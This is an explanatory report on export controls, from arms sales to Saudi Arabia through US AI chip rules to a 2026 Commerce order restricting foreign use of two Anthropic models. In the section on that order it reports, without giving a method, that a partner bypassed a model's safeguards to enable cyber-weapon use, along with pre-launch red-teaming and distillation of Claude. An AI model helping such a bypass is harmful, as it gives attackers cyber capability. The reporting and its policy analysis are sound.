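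The published criterion had a real but limited effect. It gave the campaigners grounds to sue and forced officials to examine evidence they had avoided, but those officials then applied the same criterion again and reached the same decision. Belgian courts went further, suspending or annulling several Walloon licences for arms to Saudi Arabia.

In the United States the dispute was mostly political. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed the resolutions. President Biden halted sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia in 2021 and lifted the ban in 2024, after a truce had largely held for two years. These changes partly reflected Saudi conduct, but they also followed American elections and Washington's need for Saudi help in the region.

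### Naming countries or stating criteria

A rule that names countries is easy to follow. An exporter can look up Belarus in a table, whereas deciding whether a Belarusian buyer poses a "clear risk" takes judgement and information that a small firm does not have. UN arms embargoes are probably the fairest lists of this kind, because the Security Council adopts them under a treaty that almost every state has accepted, although five governments hold a veto. SIPRI counted 14 UN embargoes in force in 2025, alongside 22 EU embargoes. It also found clear evidence of arms reaching embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen, so even legitimate embargoes can be evaded.

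The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets criteria for arms transfers. Article 6 forbids a transfer that would break a Security Council embargo or the exporter's other treaty obligations. It also forbids one if the exporting government knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires the government to assess, "in an objective and non-discriminatory manner", whether the arms could be used to commit serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, among other harms. The government must consider ways to reduce the danger and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains.

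Those articles do not distinguish between allies and other buyers. But the words "knows" and "overriding" leave a government much room to interpret them, and the treaty has no court to correct it. Some important suppliers and buyers have also stayed out. China acceded in 2020, but the United States signed and never ratified, and Russia, India and Saudi Arabia have not joined. SIPRI reports that the members held difficult discussions in 2025 about arms going to Israel and to the parties to the war in Sudan, and that many members fail to submit the reports the treaty requires.

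The EU has eight criteria, which have been legally binding on its members since 2008. They combine all three grounds for ranking:

- The second criterion covers respect for human rights and the laws of war in the buyer's country, and the sixth covers its behaviour towards other states. Both are about conduct, although the sixth also mentions the nature of the buyer's alliances.
- The seventh asks about the risk of diversion, which depends on safeguards.
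- The fifth concerns the security of member states and of "friendly and allied countries", so it lets alignment in openly.
- The remaining four deal with international obligations, conflict inside the buyer's country, peace in its region, and whether it can afford the arms.

The EU's criteria for arms exports do not all have the same force. Member states must refuse an export if there is a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war, but they need only take the security of allies into account. In 2025 the EU amended the rules to strengthen the wording on risk assessment and, according to SIPRI, to ease joint production within the EU and arms transfers to Ukraine. Easing these favours particular partners, but that is not a defect in itself, since Ukraine has a strong case on the merits as a country defending itself against invasion.

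### Whether criteria change what governments sell

Governments applying these criteria to the war in Yemen reached different decisions. Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Italy revoked licences for bombs in January 2021. France kept selling, as did Britain apart from its pause. If the wording of the criteria had determined these decisions, the governments should have acted at about the same time and because of the air strikes. Khashoggi's murder was a serious crime, but it was little evidence of the risk that Saudi aircraft would hit civilians.

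Statistical work supports the same conclusion. In *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy* (2010), Richard Perkins and Eric Neumayer studied arms exports by the United States, Britain, France and Germany after the Cold War, when all four had publicly committed to considering human rights. They compared the arms each country received with its record on human rights and democracy, allowing for other influences on sales. In general, they did not find that the exporters discriminated against abusive governments.

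This kind of study can miss some restraint. A government may follow its criteria by refusing a buyer tear gas and approving a radar, yet total sales to that buyer would hardly change. Some exporters also never apply for licences they expect to be refused. Still, if the commitments had mattered a great deal, we would expect abusive governments to have received noticeably fewer weapons.

Jennifer Erickson argues in *Dangerous Trade* (2015) that governments sign up to arms export standards largely to protect their reputation abroad, and that they change their sales mainly when a scandal threatens them at home. Germany's reaction to the Khashoggi murder fits this well. This suggests that export criteria have the most effect where journalists, parliaments and courts can find out what the government has approved.

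### What a fair procedure would require

People who disagree about Saudi Arabia or India can still ask how the decision was made. Both sides of the UN debate, and allies with complaints, make the same few demands: a government that ranks buyers should publish its reasons, say what a country could do to improve its position, allow its decisions to be reviewed, and treat similar countries alike.

| Rule | Published reasons | Route to better standing | Review | Like cases |
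|---|---|---|---|---|
| US arms-embargo list, § 126.1 | Short official notices | No general list of steps | State revises the list; the listed country has no appeal | Exceptions differ by country |
| AUKUS exemption | Yes, in the statute and the rules | Comparable controls, for two named countries | Regular review of the excluded items | Canada has a separate exemption |
| Licence exception IEC | Yes | A matching control on the same item | BIS updates its table of eligible countries | One condition for all partners |
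| Wassenaar membership | Deliberations are secret | Published factors | None, and one member can block an applicant | Montenegro says it meets every condition and is still outside |
| Nuclear exception for India | A published list of India's commitments | None for other countries | Members can consult if circumstances change | Pakistan asked and did not get one |
| EU criteria | The criteria are public; many decisions are not | Better conduct or safeguards | Courts in some member states | Members disagree about the same buyer |

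Licence exception IEC, which rewards countries for matching American controls on quantum computers and similar items, does best here because foreign governments know exactly what they must do to qualify. But the United States wrote the condition alone, so the exception meets the demand for a way to earn better treatment, but not China's demand for a share in drafting the rules.

Governments resist review more than any other demand. American law largely shields export control decisions from the courts. A company on one of BIS's lists can ask to come off it, but it must ask the officials who put it there. There are some good reasons for this. A judge may know little about missile guidance, and a public hearing could expose an informant. The second Yemen case in Britain shows that courts can protect informants by using secret evidence, but the losing side then cannot read the full judgment.

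China wants the regimes to explain why they tighten a control and to seek other states' views before they do. Wassenaar's members could accept most of that without admitting anyone new or revealing what they know about a particular buyer. The United States objects that such decisions belong to each nation, but a government can explain a decision and still make it alone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already takes public comments on many of its own rules.

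Equal treatment is the hardest requirement for outsiders to check, because a supplier can nearly always find a difference between two buyers. One test is to describe each buyer's record without naming the buyer and ask whether officials would make the same decision. India would probably still have been treated better than Pakistan in 2008, because of A. Q. Khan's proliferation network. Saudi Arabia would have had more trouble buying bombs if officials had judged its air force's record, which included bombing a funeral and a school bus, without knowing whose it was.

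## Country rules for AI chips

Governments can do little at the border to control most of what goes into an AI model, because researchers change employers and publish their methods, and anyone can copy data and software. The specialised processors that train and run models are easier to control because they are physical goods with few suppliers. A few companies, led by the American firm Nvidia, design the best ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Smuggling enough chips into China is also harder than copying a design file, because a typical server holds eight chips and a company training a leading model needs tens of thousands.

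Country rules are difficult to apply to AI chips because an owner can rent out a chip without moving it. A company in Hangzhou can train a model on servers in Malaysia, and for years the United States did not count that as an export. American rules have since shifted from restricting chips by destination to restricting them by who owns the buyer and who will use the chips.

### How BIS measures a chip

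BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP, a measure it uses in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally falls under the strictest entry on the control list. The newer B300 does about 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 54,000. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add up TPP across chips, so it can set limits for a whole data centre or country.

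### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It combined controls on destination, volume and end user, as Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, and sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy without a limit.
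- Buyers in Country Group D:5 and Macau faced a presumption of denial.
- Every other country, from Poland and Israel to India and Malaysia, had a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027.

The middle-tier cap works out at 49,924 H100s per country, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded to 50,000. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

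Suppose three Polish buyers had wanted H100s:

| Buyer | Order | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1,500 chips | 24 million | Small order, outside the cap |
| First cloud company | 30,000 chips | 475 million | Licence likely; 315 million left for Poland |
| Second cloud company | 25,000 chips | 396 million | Over the cap by about 5,000 chips |

The second company could have cut its order to 19,924 chips or asked BIS to approve it as a National Verified End User. That status required strict data-centre security and allowed the company up to about 320,000 chips over two years, outside the national cap. Poland could also have doubled its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. BIS set the cap in TPP, so it covered fewer chips if they were more powerful. The same 790 million TPP would have covered only about 14,600 B300s.

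The rule also depended a good deal on where a company had its headquarters. Companies headquartered in the top tier could apply for a broader status, Universal Verified End User. Those with this status had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed 70,000 in Poland, more than all unapproved Polish buyers together could have installed.

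### The case for the caps, and the allies' objections

The US government wanted other countries to build AI on American technology, or "American rails" as the White House put it, without letting the most powerful data centres move abroad. It warned that hostile governments were already using AI, some of it American, for surveillance and cyberattacks. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called the aim "responsible diffusion", and BIS described the rule as a response to serious circumvention. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule offers large clusters of chips to countries and companies willing to accept security conditions.

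There is a good argument for capping chip exports to middle-tier countries. If officials cannot tell which of a hundred such countries will let chips be diverted, a cap limits how many can be diverted through any one of them. It also gives each country a reason to tighten its own controls, as the AUKUS exemption did for Australia.

The allies objected that the tiers did not match any risk they could recognise. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. On the day the rule came out, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, in which a German company can normally sell a server to a Polish company as easily as to another German one. Poland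 had particular reason to complain, because it is a NATO member and BIS lets exporters ship it many sensitive dual-use goods under licence exception STA.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that it would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nobody therefore knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or driven middle-tier buyers to other suppliers. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

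### Deals in the Gulf and sales to China

The Trump administration first replaced the tiers with country-by-country negotiations. The week of BIS's announcement, President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and agreed to a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. That many B300s would have been more than twice a middle-tier country's three-year cap. Officials can tailor such a deal to the buyer, but a government that wants similar terms has no published list of what to offer.

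China, at the bottom of every American ranking, also got better terms. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, but the B300 does not. The new limit is almost nine times the TPP of the H20 (2,368), which Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules.

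The conditions are strict. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the exporter must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and check both the customer and any remote users. Total sales of a chip to China also may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The supply conditions protect American companies from having to wait behind Chinese buyers, and have little to do with how those buyers might use the chips.

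### From the buyer's address to its parent company

Since November 2023, long before these changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left some exporters unsure whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that it did. Quartz (2026) reported that the underlying question was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting such chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* told clients that exporters could no longer rely on the recipient's physical location alone.

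But the test applied only to buying chips. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to receive a single H100, but could rent ten thousand of them from a Malaysian cloud provider without a licence.

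### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and it released the text as President Trump left for a meeting with President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times wrote in *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

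Under one part of the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, in any foreign country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. That is about 758 H100s or 222 B300s. Leading companies use much larger clusters, but 758 H100s running for a year at 40% of their full speed would do about 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

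Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions that make this control harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work as a single network count as one.
- An owner that takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive needs a licence if they take it over the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from the control, however small the American share of the server's value.

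Data centres that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides on licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show a user, on the grounds that they pose a smaller threat.

The other main part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), which BIS named as places with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt as long as the seller reports to BIS every month, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas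 data centres* (2026). Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions or a lower rank in the American system.

Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 4,000 B300s:

| Owner | Customers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Malaysian banks | No, but the sale must be reported |
| Malaysian company | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
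| American cloud company | A Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 of the chips | Yes, because of the data-centre control |
| American cloud company | A Chinese online shop using 1,000 of the chips only to recommend products | No, but the sale must be reported |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Its own staff | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters as well as the destination |

If the Malaysian company built its data centre in Norway instead, it would need no licence to serve Malaysian banks but would still need one to rent 1,000 chips to the Chinese developer.

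The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers, the caps and 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. It restores the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. An ordinary Polish buyer now needs no licence, which is a better result for Poland than anything the Diffusion Rule offered. Malaysia no longer has a cap, but it now faces a licence requirement that Poland does not.

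BIS also made it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is meant for data centres unless its designer has approval, and factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show otherwise. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about earlier arrangements contestable, particularly its view of the legal status of data centres that served Chinese customers before the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

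### How many chips have leaked

Prosecutions give a minimum estimate of how much smugglers have tried to move. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers, in a case involving $390 million of transactions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in Texas against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. The prosecutors alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a scheme to send them to China. These figures can't be added together to give a total for smuggling, because they mix completed shipments with attempts and with sales whose final destination is still in dispute.

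Estimates of how many restricted AI chips have reached China vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to 750,000 to a million chips.

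Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes next, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues are suspicious because servers linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for ordinary machines. They put the value visible in trade statistics at $11 billion or more for the year. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would be about 220,000 chips.

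The price evidence is strong for the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia, but it does not justify putting Brazil on the same list. The $11 billion figure is a less certain measure of smuggling, because customs figures do not record who had a licence. An H200 that Nvidia lawfully sold to China through an American laboratory would also count as Taiwanese in China's data. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is based partly on private sources and a model that SemiAnalysis sells, so outsiders cannot check it.

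The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If a tenth of them by value did, that would be $1.2 billion, more than seven times the value in the Texas case.

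### Malaysia, Singapore and the cost of enforcement

Malaysia has the most to lose from the US rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply but asked Washington to explain how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements.

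Johari then told parliament that Malaysia had no proper records of who was importing Nvidia's chips and asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request is reasonable, since Washington has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, and American sellers know more about their customers than Malaysian customs officers do. But the lack of records also supports BIS's view of the risk, because a government without a list of importers is unlikely to notice when a shipment is re-exported.

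On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That position will be hard to maintain because the destination rule exempts American companies, while a Chinese or Malaysian investor cannot get the chips without an American licence, whatever Malaysia permits. Five days later Anwar told ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected and that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister.

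Singapore mostly defended its reputation. Its government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Two ministries said they were studying the measure (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil face the same terms, including the exemption that favours American cloud companies over their own.

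China's commerce ministry objected that the United States was interfering in trade between Chinese companies and companies in other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This complaint is stronger against the data-centre control than against an ordinary export ban. The United States is now regulating a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one in Malaysia, because of chips the Malaysian company already owns.

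Companies reacted faster than governments. Before the rule, Nvidia had told overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), which also reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. After the rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused loans for some data centres. Operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s coming up for sale, and a dealer in Shenzhen who said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

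These resales show a drawback of closing the rental route. A company that rents out chips can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses and can cut the customer off. Once the company has sold the chips to a dealer in Shenzhen, nobody outside China can do either. Fewer chips will probably reach Chinese users, because renting was legal and easier than smuggling, but those that do will be harder to take back.

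### What a destination can still tell an exporter

The country of delivery is a fair guide to who will use a thermal camera, but it can be almost no guide to who will use a chip in a data centre, because that user may be on another continent and may change from week to week. The location of the parent company is a better guide, and the identity of the customer renting the chips is better still.

Each test is also harder to check than the one before. An exporter can read a delivery address on an invoice. To find an ultimate parent, it has to trace shareholders through several countries, and front companies are set up to hide the owner. To learn who uses a data centre, it must rely on the operator, whose customers may be resellers. The exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer's software does, and the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same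 day.

The threshold leaves room for evasion too. A Chinese developer could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected data centres to get the equivalent of nearly 7,000 H100s without taking any centre over the limit, provided none had other customers from restricted countries. It could run finished models for millions of users that way, but could not easily train one large model, because training needs chips that exchange data constantly.

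This would explain why BIS added five countries to a rule about headquarters and use. BIS doubts that exporters' answers about ownership and use in these countries will be true. Unlike China's place on the D:5 list, the listing does not imply that Malaysia or Singapore is hostile. It reflects a judgement about safeguards, which a government can improve, and Malaysia's request for importers' names suggests one way to start.

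The exemption for American companies is harder to defend on the same ground. It assumes that a company with an American parent is less likely to let chips be diverted, which may be true of the largest cloud companies. But Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States itself are the largest source of China's restricted chips. They add that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The new control covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, whoever uses them.

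## Nationality and trusted-partner rules for AI models

A finished AI model is a file, which makes it easier to hide than a data centre full of chips. A model with 2 trillion weights (the learned numbers that make it work), stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Most customers of the leading American developers never receive the file. They send questions over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back answers. Since 2025 the United States has tried to control both the file and this service, and it has had more trouble controlling the service.

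### A copy, a service and an answer

Suppose a bank in Mumbai wants to use an American AI model to search its software for security flaws. The developer could give the bank a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, or keep the weights and let the bank's staff use the model remotely. Either way, the bank receives the model's outputs, such as a description of a flaw and the damage an attacker could do with it. A government can restrict the copying of the weights, the remote use of the model or the outputs. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that American export law fits some of these better than others.

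A copy of the model's weights is the easiest case in law, because the weights are the technology itself. A mistake here also does the most harm. Anyone who has the file can run it without the developer's knowledge, so a single leak ends the control, as it would with the design files for a camera. A rule about weights does not affect ordinary customers, who use the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It mainly affects foreign companies that want to host the model themselves and the developer's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and, in the long run, make it hard for American companies to hire the foreign talent they depend on.

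When customers use a model remotely, the developer can watch for abuse and cut them off. The United States could not do that with the F-14s it had sold to Iran. But the developer has to know who its customers are, and signing up with an email address and a bank card does not prove a customer's nationality.

A rule that controls a model's outputs would not restrict most customers. The US dual-use rules define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build one might be controlled. The developer would have to apply the rule by filtering each answer, and filters make mistakes.

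### Entry 4E091

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its caps on chips, also created a control-list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. About 8,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their full speed would take a year to perform that many operations. The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

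The entry applied only to closed-weight models, so a developer that published its weights for anyone to download needed no licence. This exemption made the rule workable, since BIS could hardly license every download. It also meant that the control could restrict access only to capabilities that closed models had and open ones lacked.

BIS required a licence to export closed weights to any destination, including allies. It reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that any export raises the risk of theft, even if the recipient is a vetted organisation in an allied country with a strong export control system. BIS said it chose to control the weights rather than the model's design or code because developers often publish the basic design, and a rival can reverse-engineer much of the rest more easily than it can train a new set of weights.

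Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, officials were to judge each licence application by the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security the recipient promised. Companies from the eighteen partner countries in the top tier for chips could receive controlled weights under a licence exception. In the rule's list of warning signs, BIS also told cloud companies to be careful about helping a company train a model large enough to be controlled if that company or its parent had its headquarters in certain destinations. Without that warning, a foreign company could have avoided the control by renting American computers and training its own model on them.

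BIS never enforced any of this, and its November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes. The entry was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department first used export controls to restrict access to a model in June 2026, but Commerce relied on other provisions.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's two newest and most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

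Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. Within hours it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model at the centre of the dispute.

Commerce used the dual-use rules' definition of a foreign person, which leaves out American citizens and permanent residents. For organisations, the definition depends on where they are incorporated. Taken literally, it sorted users in some odd ways:

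| User | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|
| American citizen living in Berlin | No |
| Iranian citizen with permanent residence in Texas | No |
| Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic | Yes |
| British researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Company incorporated in Delaware with a Chinese parent | Not to the company, but to its foreign staff |

For chips, BIS treats a subsidiary according to where its parent company is headquartered. It did not do so here, so it treated a Chinese group's American subsidiary more favorably than the British government, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

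The order also treated all foreign countries alike, unlike almost every other rule on who may receive American technology, so Canadians and North Koreans were in the same group. Commerce began to distinguish between them later in the month, when it let named trusted partners use the models again. Permission then depended on whether an organisation was on a list, as it does for Emirati buyers of thermal cameras. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

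### What the government feared, and what Anthropic answered

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He described the order as a reluctant last resort and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

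Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws, which were already known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Before the launch, the company, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a bypass that worked broadly. Anthropic accepted that someone probably would eventually, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop abuse. The company argued that if one narrow bypass was enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

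Outsiders could not check either account. Anthropic had a product to protect, and the government never published its evidence. Part of the company's case can still be assessed. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, losing access to Fable 5 would have hindered a foreign attacker very little, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This led some to suspect that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

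Even on the government's account, nationality was a strange test, because an American criminal could exploit a weakness in the model's safeguards as easily as a foreign criminal could. If the danger was as grave as Sacks said, the right response was to withdraw the model from everyone. Anthropic did so, but only because it had no way to tell which users were American. A company that had checked passports could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans.

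The most likely reason for the odd fit is that no American statute gave Commerce a general power to recall an unsafe model, while export controls let it act against foreigners at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) similarly suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may be able to use only one-off private orders.

### Whether using a model is an export

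The Commerce Department had two theories of how Anthropic was exporting the model. One was that Anthropic sent it out of the country. The other was that Anthropic released it to foreigners inside the United States, which would be a deemed export to their home countries.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the second theory in particular. The regulations cover releases of "technology" or source code, and a customer who asks a question and reads the answer sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. If answering a question releases nothing, Commerce had no authority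 over foreigners inside the United States.

BIS had also found in several advisory opinions that a company does not export software by letting customers abroad use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

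The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with Claude. Distillation copies part of what the model's developer built, without access to the weights. But it requires systematic questioning on a large scale, and a student who asks Fable 5 to check an essay copies nothing of the model. This argument would support limiting how much any one customer may use without a licence, but not banning all foreign use.

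Commerce could also have argued that particular answers are controlled technology. That would have avoided the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce restricted the two models by name and did not identify any outputs or say which controlled items they could help build.

Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations do not control software that is already widely disseminated. This defence requires that using the model counts as receiving it, whereas the first was that use does not count and so there was no export. If use does count, hundreds of millions of people had received the model before the order arrived, and it was arguably too widespread to control. This defence is weaker than the first, because the exemption is meant for software that people can pass on freely, and Anthropic's customers had no copy to pass on.

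Commerce would not have done much better under other laws. The Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia, but the sanctions statute it uses exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The emergency order on information technology was written to keep foreign products out of the United States, so it is a poor basis for restricting exports of American ones.

BIS's November rule on rented chips imposed conditions on the chips, which are exported, but even there BIS did not declare that renting is an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote use without entirely overturning it. A hosted model running on a server in Virginia involves no comparable shipment for BIS to regulate. BIS would therefore have had a harder time giving the June order a permanent basis, and would probably need Congress to do so.

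### A rule made by letter

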